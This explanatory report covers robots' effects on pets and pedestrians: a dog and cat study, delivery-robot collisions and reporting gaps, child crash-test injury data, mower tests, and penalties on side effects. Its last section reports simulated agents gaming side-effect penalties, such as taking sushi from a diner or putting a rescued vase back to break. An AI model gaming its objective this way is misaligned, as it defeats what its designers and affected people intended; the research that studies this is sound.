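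Nobody tested smooth curves, so the result doesn't count against them. Zhang and Smith think the repeated stopping and turning may have upset the dog because she couldn't tell what the robot would do next. The curved pass also lasted 15.6 seconds instead of 13.3, so she spent longer near the robot. Commercial delivery robots are much larger than the test robot, move at walking pace and steer smoothly. Her reactions to them in the street had typically lasted a minute or more. One dog and six trials are enough to suggest problems to investigate, but not to estimate how dogs in general respond.

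Even in a larger study, it would be hard to judge a dog's welfare from its behaviour. A dog that stares at a robot may be afraid or just interested, and in the first trial this dog backed away and then followed the robot. Accepting a treat is a well-established sign that a dog has calmed down, but hunger and training could also affect how quickly it takes the treat. She reacted less in the last trials, which suggests that she had got used to the robot, but a dog can stop showing unease while still feeling it. A single observer watched her and took notes at the same time, without video, and could see which path the robot was taking. The researchers acknowledge that this may have shortened the recorded times. Video scored by people who can't see the robot would remove some of these errors, and heart-rate measurements would give a check that doesn't depend on interpreting posture.

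### A robot arm built to play with cats

Designing a robot around particular animals took a lot of work in Cat Royale, an art project in Britain. Three cats from one family shared a purpose-built enclosure with a robot arm for six hours a day over 12 days, and the arm offered them more than 500 games and treats. Schneiders and colleagues, who worked with the artists, report that the project took 18 months to design and needed approval from three ethics boards.

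Much of the cats' protection came from the room, which had high walkways and dens where they could watch or retreat, and kept their food, litter trays and sleeping areas out of the robot's reach. This let the cats decide whether to take part, which the team treated as a form of consent alongside the owner's permission. The arm was light, reached 76 centimetres and could carry at most half a kilogram, so a cat could easily get away from it.

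An operator supervised every movement while holding down a dead man's switch, a button that lets the robot move only while it is pressed. On the third day, a feather boa the arm was swinging caught on a pipe, which might have broken and hit the cats. The operator let go, the arm stopped, and the team later shortened the stick that held the boa. A separate emergency stop could cut all power, but the operators never had to use it to protect a cat.

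A welfare officer scored each cat's stress every 15 minutes on a scale from 1 (fully relaxed) to 7 (terrified), or about 288 scores per cat over 72 hours. The officer judged facial expression and body language, so the scores share some of the dog study's uncertainty, but the officer was a specialist who watched the same three cats for 12 days.

The stated aim of the software that chose the games was to make the cats happy, but it learned from a score of 0 to 5 for how eagerly each cat played. The artists rejected 226 of its proposals, some because they were repetitive or the equipment was blocked, and others because a cat had already eaten enough treats. A cat's enthusiasm for treats doesn't match its dietary needs, so a system trained on enthusiasm alone could easily overfeed it. Like the litter box, this system was designed for an animal but didn't account for all of the animal's interests.

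The cats behaved unpredictably despite careful planning. On the tenth day, one of them, Clover, discovered that she could overpower one of the arm's joints by pulling a toy at the right angle. This triggered an error that briefly left the operator unable to control the arm. Clover dragged the toy away, and its string tipped over the water fountain. The team considered this good for her because she had caught her prey. The incident was harmless partly because the arm was too weak to resist her.

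No cat had to leave the project because of stress or injury, and the cats waited at the enclosure door, apparently to be let in. The team did not formally evaluate whether the cats benefited. The project also does not show how other cats would cope, since it included only three, chosen partly because they already lived together.

Schneiders and colleagues doubt that people could use the set-up at home as it is, because it is large and expensive and needs staff. Owners can copy its cheaper features by giving a cat a high perch, keeping its food and litter off the robot's route, and running the robot only when someone is there to stop it.

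## How do delivery robots block and injure pedestrians?

Pedestrians who meet a delivery robot on the pavement haven't agreed to its use, unlike the restaurant and the customer. Starship Technologies has launched its robots on many American university campuses, while Serve Robotics, Coco Robotics and Avride operate on city streets. Remote staff can take over a robot that gets into difficulty. In Chicago, a person always monitors each Coco robot, while Serve's robots largely drive themselves, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026).

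Most pedestrians walk around a robot that is in their way. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which researchers steered a robot so that it did not react to the people around it, and people tended to avoid it or stop to look. This habit reduces collisions even when the robot does nothing to prevent them, but it depends on people seeing the robot in time and being able to step aside or off the curb, which not everyone can do.

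### A robot on the curb ramp

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street. A Starship robot was sitting on the curb ramp she needed to get onto the pavement. It did not cross with the other pedestrians and did not move as the walk signal was ending, according to the text of her CityLab essay on the website of NCDJ, an American centre for disability journalism. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, according to her account in Policy Options. She escaped by climbing the curb beside the ramp "in a panic", as Girma (2020) quotes her.

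A robot waiting on a ramp to cross the street can keep a wheelchair user from getting out of the road, Ackerman explained in a tweet that Food On Demand reprinted. The robot does not move until it senses a safe time to cross, and if the light changes first, the person is stuck in moving traffic. The robots apparently waited on ramps routinely before crossing, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*.

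Where a robot waits can determine whether a wheelchair user can get past it. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide waits on a ramp 120 centimetres wide. In the middle, it leaves 35 centimetres on each side, too little for a power wheelchair, which is typically 60 to 70 centimetres wide. At one edge, it leaves 70 centimetres, which is barely enough. If it waits on the pavement beside the ramp, the whole width stays free. The robot's trip takes almost the same time in all three cases, so an objective that counts only the trip does not reward keeping the ramp clear. By the strict test described earlier, the objective would then be at fault, since a robot with perfect sensors could still wait in the middle.

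Starship replied that its footage showed Ackerman had been able to get onto the pavement, according to The Spoon. This is compatible with Ackerman's account, since she did reach the pavement, but the company did not say whether she had used the ramp or climbed the curb. Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a pavement earlier that month.

The university and Starship took the robots off the street after Ackerman's complaint. Tests resumed once Starship had changed its software, and the university declared the service operational in January, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. The speed of the change suggests the problem was fairly easy to fix once the company knew about it.

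### A robot that stopped in front of a scooter

Serve's system for making its robots give way to pedestrians failed in West Hollywood, California, on 12 September 2025. A robot repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, who was riding a mobility scooter and filmed the encounter. When he accelerated to get around the robot, it stopped and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* reported that his scooter had been malfunctioning since the collision.

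Serve examined the incident and accepted much of this account. Its safety system, designed to predict where pedestrians intended to go and let them pass, had instead put the robot in Chaney's way. The robot then stopped completely because it sensed a pedestrian close by. Serve called this the robot's fail-safe state, which it enters when it detects trouble.

Serve did not explain how a system designed to yield could do the opposite. The robot and the rider may have kept moving to the same side, as two people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor. If the software predicts that the scooter will go left, it steers the robot right. If the rider has also turned right to avoid the robot, the software updates its prediction and steers left, just as the rider tries the left. Each correction is reasonable on its own, but the rider never gets a clear path. A robot that picked one side early and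 kept to it might be easier to pass.

The final stop removed the robot's own speed, but not the scooter's. The distance a rider needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the scooter's speed, t is the rider's reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the rider needs 3 metres. If the robot halts across the path 1 metre ahead, the scooter hits it in half a second, before the rider has begun to brake. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements from the incident. They show that a full stop is safe for the rider only if the robot makes it early enough or out of the way, which also matters for the penalties and constraints discussed later.

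Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Some viewers accused him of staging the collision for a lawsuit, and others sent death threats. He denied wanting money and asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. The company's statement is the best evidence against the accusation of staging, since Serve had reason to blame Chaney if its records supported that. The statement doesn't establish how close the robot was when it braked or whether he could have avoided it.

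The Pittsburgh robot was apparently not designed to keep the ramp clear. Serve's robot was explicitly designed to yield to pedestrians, but its prediction was wrong, and its fallback was based on the assumption that a stationary robot would do no harm.

### Two injuries in court

More serious injuries have led to lawsuits in which the facts are still disputed. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, was 73 when a Starship robot allegedly knocked her down on the Tempe campus on 22 September 2023. *Robot delivery gone wrong* (FOX 10 Phoenix, 2026), which took its details from court records in July 2026, reports that the robot crossed in front of her and she then tried to walk behind it. Her lawsuit claims that it reversed without warning and struck her lower leg, causing "severe, debilitating and permanent injuries". The court has not ruled on this account, and the report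 contains no reply from Starship.

To explain the reversal, the complaint alleges that the robot's software and sensors were defective, and that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into Perez. If the robot reversed on its own, the useful remedies are better rear detection, a slower reversing speed or an audible warning. If the operator steered it, the robot may need to block commands that would back it into somebody. Video and control logs could show which happened.

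Cyclist Conor Shannon broke his shoulder and injured his head in a collision with an Avride robot in Jersey City. A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 that the robot had pulled into the street directly in front of him (*New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'*, 2026). She said it quickly tried to turn and finish its delivery, so she blocked it with her leg while she took photographs, and then it drove on. Shannon hired a lawyer to sue Avride and Uber. Avride declined to comment on the case but said its robots are programmed to follow traffic laws and safety regulations.

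Ahern's account gives Shannon's claim some support from outside the lawsuit, but it doesn't show what the robot's sensors detected or whether a remote operator was involved. Ahern also described the robot leaving. A robot that resumes its delivery after hitting someone may not have registered the collision, or its software may have treated the collision as an obstacle it had cleared. Either way, the injured person would need a bystander to stop the robot or call for help.

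Shannon's lawyer said in May 2026 that Shannon's injury might be the first serious one reported from a delivery robot. Perez was allegedly injured more than two years before that, but news of her lawsuit didn't come out until July.

### Who counts the incidents?

Even a minor collision can be difficult to report. In spring 2026, an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind on a Philadelphia street corner, and she said it then came at her once or twice more. The robot weighed about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), but she came away with only a scratch. She then spent about half a day making perhaps ten phone calls to report it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, 2026). Uber's support line didn't seem to know that the robots were in Philadelphia, and the state consumer bureau sent her to an authority that doesn't regulate them.

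Pennsylvania requires operators to report incidents to the state transport department, PennDOT, within 24 hours, and Avride had done so. Its report was the first official one under the state's 2020 law on delivery robots. That law came too late to cover the incidents in Pittsburgh. Avride described "minor contact" during a turn that the robot had already begun. No federal agency appears to collect such reports. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested asking the highway safety agency, which said that a slow robot on a pavement isn't a motor vehicle.

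Chicago has more data because it has run a pilot programme with Coco since late 2024 and with Serve since September 2025. In 2025 the two companies reported a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles (48,000 kilometres) on the city's pavements, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. But a petition to pause the programme had gathered around 850 incident reports from residents by February 2026, according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026).

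If "a handful" means five, the companies reported one incident for every 6,000 miles. The residents' 850 reports work out to one for every 35 miles, about 170 times as many. But the residents' total runs into February while the mileage covers only 2025, and the two records count different things, so the ratio can't be used to measure concealment.

The companies' permits require them to report injuries, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. The most common complaint in the petition was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. A rule that covers only injuries would not require a report about the robot in Pittsburgh, since Ackerman got out of the road unhurt. The companies' reports also include some harm to robots, such as a Coco machine recovered from a canal and three Serve machines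 that someone had flipped over.

Robot companies may disagree with residents about whether someone was injured. A 33-year-old man said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus. A Serve representative said he "simply walked away" without visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on the flag meant to make it easier to see. He also needed stitches. The two accounts may describe the same accident, so someone counting injuries from news reports couldn't be sure whether to count one or two.

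The petition has different weaknesses. Its optional incident field is filled in by visitors to a website that opposes the robots, and nobody appears to have checked the entries against video. Several people can report the same robot. No Sidewalk Bots acknowledges in *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025) that some entries aren't incidents, because residents also used the field to raise worries about surveillance. The petition also misses incidents, since many people who had to step into the road will never have heard of it. Entries rose from just over 350 in early December 2025 to more than 1,000 by May 2026, but press coverage of the campaign could account for much of the growth.

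Complaints to officials are also incomplete. Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward was an early testing ground, said he had received "only a handful of questions" from residents, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). In 2022, the city planned to use calls to 311, its non-emergency line, to evaluate the pilot, Supply Chain Dive reported. But it didn't create a 311 category for the robots until December 2025, a year after Coco's launch.

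Even 30,000 miles without an accident would be too few to rule out rare, serious ones. If no accident of a given kind happens in n miles, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. For 30,000 miles, that is one accident per 10,000 miles.

Direct observation avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on people to complain. In a five-day study at Northern Arizona University, researchers documented 40 dangerous near-misses between robots and pedestrians and 60 moderate-risk encounters. Policy Options reports that the robots were to blame in most of them. Near-misses aren't injuries, and five days on a campus may not represent a city, but a similar study in Chicago would give a count that doesn't depend on the companies or their critics.

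### Broken glass and a longer pilot

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot hit another shelter. Nobody was hurt, but the crashes showed how a robot could injure someone outside its visible path, such as a person sitting or standing behind the glass.

Serve's chief executive said that three sensors had failed at once, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). The company relies on one sensor to catch what another misses. As a hypothetical example, if each of three sensors misses an obstacle 1% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a million approaches (0.01³). But several sensors can miss clean glass in dull light at the same time. If such conditions occurred in one approach in 1,000 and made all three sensors fail, joint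 failures would be about 1,000 times as common. The same reasoning applies to any bystander who is hard for every sensor to detect.

Coco said that before its robot crashed, a remote operator had decided to steer through the shelter to get around a post, and the light had made the glass hard to detect. Coco then told its operators never to drive through bus shelters, and Serve slowed its robots near them. Both rules protect people at shelters even when the sensors fail to detect the glass.

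A fleet can also block a pavement when no single robot would. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement after what the company called a deployment error. They had all changed route at the same time as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Requiring each robot to leave a passable gap beside itself might not prevent this, because two robots can each leave a gap and still block the pavement together.

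The companies argue that their robots make streets safer by replacing cars. They have a strong case on the severity of collisions, because a 2-ton car at 30 miles per hour has nearly 1,000 times the kinetic energy of a 68-kilogram robot at 5 miles per hour, the top speed that Serve and Coco give for their machines. Whether pedestrians benefit overall depends on how many robot trips replace car trips, since cyclists or couriers on foot would otherwise make some of the deliveries. The robots also shift some of the danger from the road to the pavement, where wheelchair users and people with pushchairs had less reason to expect a vehicle.

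The pilot is still running and will end after May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Alderman Daniel La Spata refused further expansion in the 1st Ward in February 2026, after 83.7% of survey respondents strongly disagreed with it. In early December, however, Serve expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). City departments review monthly reports from both companies, and the petition's organizer, Josh Robertson, has asked them to publish their safety and accessibility data before the council decides.

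### What videos and interviews add

Online videos show details that incident counts leave out. Yu and colleagues analysed 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots to find situations in which the robot needed to communicate, and 2,067 comments on those videos to learn people's attitudes. They identified three main uses for better signals: negotiating a path when several people are involved, explaining unexpected behaviour, and asking for help when the robot is stuck.

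The first two apply to the West Hollywood case. A light or spoken message indicating which side the robot would take might have let Chaney choose the other side. But a signal helps only if the robot follows it, and Serve's robot kept changing course.

Like the anecdotes about vacuums and pets, the videos can't show how often such encounters happen. Yu and colleagues also warn that online videos may be staged and that researchers seldom know who made them. A person who needs both hands to control a wheelchair may be less able to film an encounter, so the people most affected could be underrepresented in the videos.

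*Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) draws on 24 interviews in Seattle and Pittsburgh with government officials, disabled activists, commercial representatives and operators of small vehicles such as e-scooters. It found that pavement robots could bring back barriers that disability activists had long fought to remove. Ackerman, a co-author, was also the best-known person affected by these robots, so the team had first-hand knowledge of the problem but also a stake in it. The interviews describe kinds of harm and how policy deals with them, but they do not measure how common those harms are.

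Another research team interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users. The team showed them a video and pictures of delivery robots, so many of their answers concern encounters they imagined. All 15 worried about losing space on the pavement. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots together. Two of them hesitated even though the picture showed gaps, because they couldn't tell whether they would fit through or what the robots would do next. Several said they would leave the pavement to let a robot pass, though one added that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass.

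Three participants pointed out that a robot may stop where a wheelchair needs to go. Steering around it takes effort and precision, especially in a manual chair. Another robot stopped about a foot from the nose of Haben Girma's guide dog. Girma hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed put.

Although 80% of the participants were interested in using delivery robots themselves, the group disagreed about design. Small robots take up less room but are harder to see from a wheelchair, and spoken commands are convenient for some people but may fail for those with strong accents. It is therefore risky for a company to settle on a design after consulting only one disabled person.

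The same team interviewed eight robotics practitioners, half from industry and half from universities, and ran four workshops that each paired a practitioner with a disabled participant. An engineer at a large company said that developers work first on tasks with high impact and low effort. When they measure impact by the number of people affected, accessibility can become a lower priority even if the harm to each person is severe. The engineer said companies might prioritize it only after a problem occurs, as Starship appears to have done in Pittsburgh.

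## Why are children at greater risk from the same robot?

A robot that would hit an adult on the shin can hit a small child in the chest or head. In July 2016, a commercial security robot knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, according to his mother, Tiffany Teng. The robot, a Knightscope K5, is 5 feet (1.5 metres) tall and weighs 300 pounds (136 kilograms). Teng said that it hit her son's head, that he fell face down, and that it kept moving. Farber reported in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (2016) that the robot ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break.

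Knightscope's chief executive said the company was thankful that nobody was seriously hurt. The company later disputed Teng's account, saying the robot had veered away and stopped, and the boy had run into it. If Teng is right, the robot failed to detect a child even after touching him. Even in Knightscope's version, steering away and stopping did not prevent the collision, because the child was moving too. Teng also said a security guard had told her that the same robot hurt another child days earlier.

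A person's height determines which part of the body the robot hits, and the person's mass affects how hard the impact throws them. If the robot and the person move off together after the impact, their shared speed is

v′ = v × M / (M + m)

where v is the robot's speed, M is its mass and m is the mass of the person, who was standing still. A 60-kilogram robot at 3.1 metres per second would throw a 15-kilogram child forward at 2.5 metres per second, but an 81.5-kilogram adult at only 1.3. This simple formula ignores friction and the robot's motor, which may go on pushing.

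### Crash tests with a child and an adult dummy

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, measured collisions like these at a Swiss car-crash facility. They used Qolo, a mobility device for people with lower-body disabilities. It weighed 60 kilograms on its own, about as much as the 68-kilogram delivery robot that bumped into a pedestrian in Philadelphia, and 133 kilograms with a dummy rider.

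A rail system drove the device into one of two dummies at about 1.0, 1.5 or 3.1 metres per second. The child dummy weighed 15 kilograms and stood 1.05 metres tall, about the size of a child aged three to five. The adult dummy, which represented an average-sized American man, weighed 81.5 kilograms and stood 1.8 metres tall. The researchers mounted a flat nylon plate on the front of the device, at a height where it would hit the child dummy's head, chest or lower legs, or the adult dummy's lower legs.

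| Speed | Child's head, 133 kg device | Child's chest, 133 kg device | Child's chest, 60 kg device | Adult's shin, 133 kg device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | Very low | Not significant | Not significant | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | Very low | Not significant | Not significant | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 14% | 50.8% | 32.4% | 33.2% |

The adult's 33.2% and the child's 32.4% are probabilities of very different injuries. The child's figures are for a serious injury, level 3 or higher on the scale that car-safety researchers use, while the adult's are for a broken shinbone, a moderate injury at level 2.

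The paper's abstract gives the child's risk of serious chest injury as 50% without mentioning that this came from the 133-kilogram device. The risk from a delivery-sized robot is 32.4%, still above the 20% upper limit for serious injury used in European car-safety ratings. The two devices hit with almost the same peak force, but the heavier one pushed the ribs in by 27.6 millimetres, compared with 23.4 for the lighter one. Each condition had only one or two impacts at around this speed, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

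For the head, the researchers used the head injury criterion, which combines how hard the head accelerates with how long this lasts:

HIC = the highest value of T × A^2.5

where T is a time window of up to 15 milliseconds and A is the average acceleration in that window, in multiples of gravity. The child's score was 10 at 1.0 metre per second, 44 at 1.5 and 549 at 3.1. Doubling the speed from 1.5 to 3.1 therefore raised the score more than twelvefold and took it past 500, which the paper treats as the limit for an acceptable 5% risk. At 3.1 metres per second, the child also had a 20% risk of serious neck injury.

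The decimal places make these percentages look more certain than they are. Too few injuries of this kind have been documented well in children to produce reliable risk curves, so the researchers scaled adult curves down to a child's body. The child dummy's chest is stiffer than a real child's, and its sensors cannot detect damage to the organs behind the ribs. The researchers also used one male dummy to represent all adults. Women under 40 have 1.68 times the risk of a broken shinbone that men of the same age have, and the risk rises further in old age.

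The plate could also hit a child's head or chest at any height the researchers chose, but where a real robot hits depends on its shape. A low delivery robot may be too short to hit a standing five-year-old's head, but the K5 is taller than any toddler. The tests covered only rolling machines with a flat front, not humanoids, whose swinging legs can move much faster than their bodies. WinFuture's *Unitree G1* (2026) reported that a humanoid robot kicked a child in the stomach at a demonstration in China in June 2026.

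### The danger from the fall

Even a slow collision can be dangerous if the child falls. The researchers let the dummies fall onto concrete and measured the impact with the ground. In 7 of the child dummy's 14 trials, that impact had a more than 50% chance of causing a serious head injury. The same was true of one of the adult dummy's three falls, but three falls are too few for a useful comparison.

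Slowing the robot did not soften the dummy's landing. A head that drops freely from 90 centimetres hits the ground at about 4.2 metres per second, faster than the robot moved in any test. A slower robot pushes more gently and so is less likely to knock someone over, but the tests could not measure how much less likely, because a dummy cannot take a step to recover its balance or put out its hands. A healthy adult who sees the robot coming often can, but a toddler or a frail older person may not.

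In 18% of the falls, the body folded and the shoulders landed first, which kept the head score below 500. A crash test with a limp dummy therefore shows reasonably well what a bad fall does to the head, but not how often a robot would cause one.

### When the child is moving too

Injury depends on closing speed, which is how fast the robot and the child approach each other. In a head-on collision their speeds add, and if the robot catches up with a child walking the same way, the child's speed is subtracted from the robot's. The closing speed of 3.1 metres per second in the tests is possible with a robot moving no faster than a brisk walk. It could represent a child running at 1.5 m/s into a robot moving at 1.6 m/s, or a child walking at 1.1 m/s into a robot moving at 2.0 m/s.

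Stopping the robot leaves the other party's speed unchanged, as in the scooter collision in West Hollywood. A child who runs into a parked robot at 1.5 metres per second hits it as hard as a robot moving at that speed would hit a child standing still, and a five-year-old can easily run at twice that speed.

To study speeds and masses they had not tested, Paez-Granados and Billard fitted a mathematical model to the head impacts. It treats the head and the robot as two elastic discs, with an effective mass of

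m = 1 / (1/m_robot + 1/m_head)

The dummy's head weighs 2.7 kilograms, so the effective mass in a collision is 2.58 kilograms for a 60-kilogram robot and 2.65 for a 133-kilogram one. More than doubling the robot's weight barely matters because the light head is knocked away either way. In the model, head injuries fall substantially only for robots under 10 kilograms, which includes most robot vacuums but not delivery robots.

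According to the model, the risk of a skull fracture in children aged 3 to 12 reaches 5% at 1.41 metres per second. Serve and Coco say their robots in Chicago have a top speed of 5 miles per hour (2.24 metres per second), which is 59% faster than that.

How worrying this is depends on what the 1.41 refers to. The paper calls it a relative speed, which would mean that a robot at full speed exceeds the threshold even if the child is standing still. But the dummy's head score at 1.5 metres per second was less than a tenth of the limit. The paper's chart of robot speeds also assumes that the pedestrian is moving at 1.5 metres per second. The model predicts concussion in small children from a robot moving at only 0.15 metres per second, which is hard to believe unless most of the impact speed comes from the child's own movement.

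If 1.41 metres per second is the robot's own speed, the closing speed at the threshold is 2.91 metres per second, which fits the crash results much better. A Chicago robot at full speed would then exceed the threshold only if the child were approaching at about 0.7 metres per second, a slow walk, or faster. The model may instead count very brief peaks in acceleration, which could justify the lower threshold. Either way, 5 miles per hour is too fast for a robot to meet a walking child head-on.

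The companies told CBS News that their robots slow down near pedestrians, so a robot may hit a child at much less than its top speed, but only if it detects the child early enough. A robot braking at 2 metres per second squared travels 75 centimetres while slowing from 5 miles per hour to 1.41 metres per second, plus the distance it covers before it starts braking. If a child stepped out from behind a parked car half a metre ahead, the robot would hit the child at more than 1.41 metres per second.

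Softer surfaces on the robot reduce injuries even when it reacts too late. In the simulations, replacing nylon with rubber cut the head injury score by up to 93%. A cut that large would lower the score from the fastest head impact from 549 to about 38, less than the dummy scored at half the speed. The researchers had checked the model only against crashes with nylon, although its results agree with earlier work on playground surfaces. Rubber on the robot would not protect a child who fell from the impact with the pavement.

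### Model feet and arms under robot mowers

A robot mower is dangerous because of its blades. A crawling child has hands and feet at blade height, and an older child may want to see what is underneath the mower. Unlike hedgehogs, children have been represented in mower tests for years, using model body parts.

In 2018, Stiftung Warentest found that all eight robot mowers it tested recognized a standing child as an obstacle, but two did not stop for a crawling child and drove over the dummy's feet (The Star, 2018). By 2022, the sensors stopped the blades before any mower injured the model child's foot, but almost all of the mowers cut its arm, according to *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022). The one exception, the Einhell Freelexo, earned only a "satisfactory" for mowing.

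The test used a wooden rod 4 centimetres thick and 55 centimetres long to represent a child's arm. Unlike an upright foot, an arm lying flat can slide under the mower's edge without triggering the bump sensor, as a small hedgehog can. A rod doesn't cry out or pull away, so the test can't show how badly a real child would be hurt. The Star's *Cutting edge robot mowers won't stop for toddler fingers, tests show* (2022) reported that a toddler whose arm, hand or fingers got in the way would more than likely suffer severe injuries.

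The European safety standard for robot mowers also uses model feet. A tester pushes the foot, tilted by up to 15 degrees, against the edge of the housing until the horizontal force reaches 20 newtons (about the weight of 2 kilograms) or the housing moves. The mower fails if the foot reaches the path of the blades. The standard used only an adult's foot until an amendment from the European standards body CENELEC, *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2018), added a standing child's foot. A second amendment (2020) added a kneeling child's foot, though manufacturers could use the older version until September 2022. Neither amendment added a hand or an arm.

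A mower can meet the standard and still be dangerous to a child on the grass. *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reports that seven of the eight mowers in the organization's 2024 test passed the European test for children's feet, but that the organization applied stricter tests of its own and marked all eight down.

Other consumer organizations also use model feet but disagree about how much a failure should count. The British organization Which? puts a model foot wearing a training shoe in the mower's path at various angles. In the worst failures, the mower climbs onto the foot while still cutting, and Which? then lowers its score, as Martin explains in *How we test robot lawn mowers*. A mower that cuts grass very well can offset part of that penalty. The Australian organization CHOICE refuses to recommend any mower that fails, whatever its score, according to *How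 we test robot lawnmowers*.

### Children injured by mowers

Records of children hurt by robot mowers are hard to find, and most available injury statistics describe other machines. Lawnmowers injure about 10,000 children a year in the United States, and about 5% of these injuries lead to amputations, according to *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*. About a quarter of the injured children are under five, and their injuries are often more serious than older children's.

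*Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment* (Koskimäki and Sinikumpu, 2026) describes ten children under 13 who needed surgery for mower injuries at a Finnish hospital between 2009 and 2023. None of the children had been operating the mower, and ride-on mowers caused eight of the ten accidents.

Robot mowers could prevent some of these injuries by replacing larger machines. Which?'s *Is it time to buy a robot mower?* argues that their collision sensors and tucked-in blades "massively" reduce the risks behind about 6,500 mower accidents a year in Britain. This is plausible, since a small robot has much less power than a ride-on mower and carries no passengers. But some earlier models were less carefully designed. In 2008, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 530 LawnBott robot mowers because the blades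 kept turning when someone lifted the machine and a foot could get past the side shield. The CPSC called both defects a serious laceration hazard in its recall notice.

A fair comparison of robot and ordinary mowers would use the number of injuries per hour that a child spends near a running mower. An ordinary mower is loud, runs for perhaps an hour a week and usually has an adult at the controls who can see the child. A robot mower is quiet and may run every day while the adults are indoors. For mowers in public areas, the European standard requires a warning sign with the words "Supervise children!", which leaves the child's safety to an adult who may not know that the mower has started.

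## Can penalizing impact protect a bystander?

Night bans and rules against driving through bus shelters each prevent a harm that someone has already thought of. AI safety researchers have looked for a method that doesn't require listing harms in advance. One idea is to lower a robot's reward for any change it makes to its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues suggested this in 2016 and called the penalty an impact regularizer. The robot could still act, but would favour ways of doing its task that disturb little else.

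Lindner and colleagues give the general formula as

reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The specified reward is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline is a state used for comparison, such as the garden as it would be if the mower had stayed in its dock. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and the penalty weight, λ, sets how much that number counts against the task. The designer has to choose the baseline, d and λ, and a bad choice of any one can leave a hedgehog or a wheelchair user unprotected.

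### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the robot's starting state. But gardens change on their own, and a penalty for every departure from that state would give a robot mower a reason to stop a hedgehog from walking away. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, demonstrated the problem in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moved along a belt towards a diner, who would eat it. The robot only had to reach a goal square and could do so just as quickly without touching the dish. Under two of the three penalties tested with this baseline, it took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would have been a permanent departure from the starting state.

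The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the robot has no reason to stop a diner from eating sushi, because the diner would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting. In another test, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline for the rest of the run. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

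*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing from the robot's current state. The robot is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking it later. To include delayed harm, the robot simulates one future in which it takes the action and then does nothing more, and another in which it does nothing from now on.

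### Counting the states a robot can no longer reach

Krakovna and colleagues' deviation measure, relative reachability, is based on how many possible states the robot has put out of reach. In a world without chance, the reachability of state y from state x is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps the robot needs to get from x to y and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is exactly 1, reachability is 1 when the robot can get there at all and 0 when it can't. The deviation is then

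d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s))

where R(x, s) is the reachability of s from x.

A simpler measure counts only whether the robot can return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test where the robot had to push a box out of its way, the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner and a slightly longer one left it movable. Neither route allowed an exact return to the start, so the simpler measure gave the robot no reason to take the longer one. Relative reachability did, because a box stuck in a corner makes more states unreachable.

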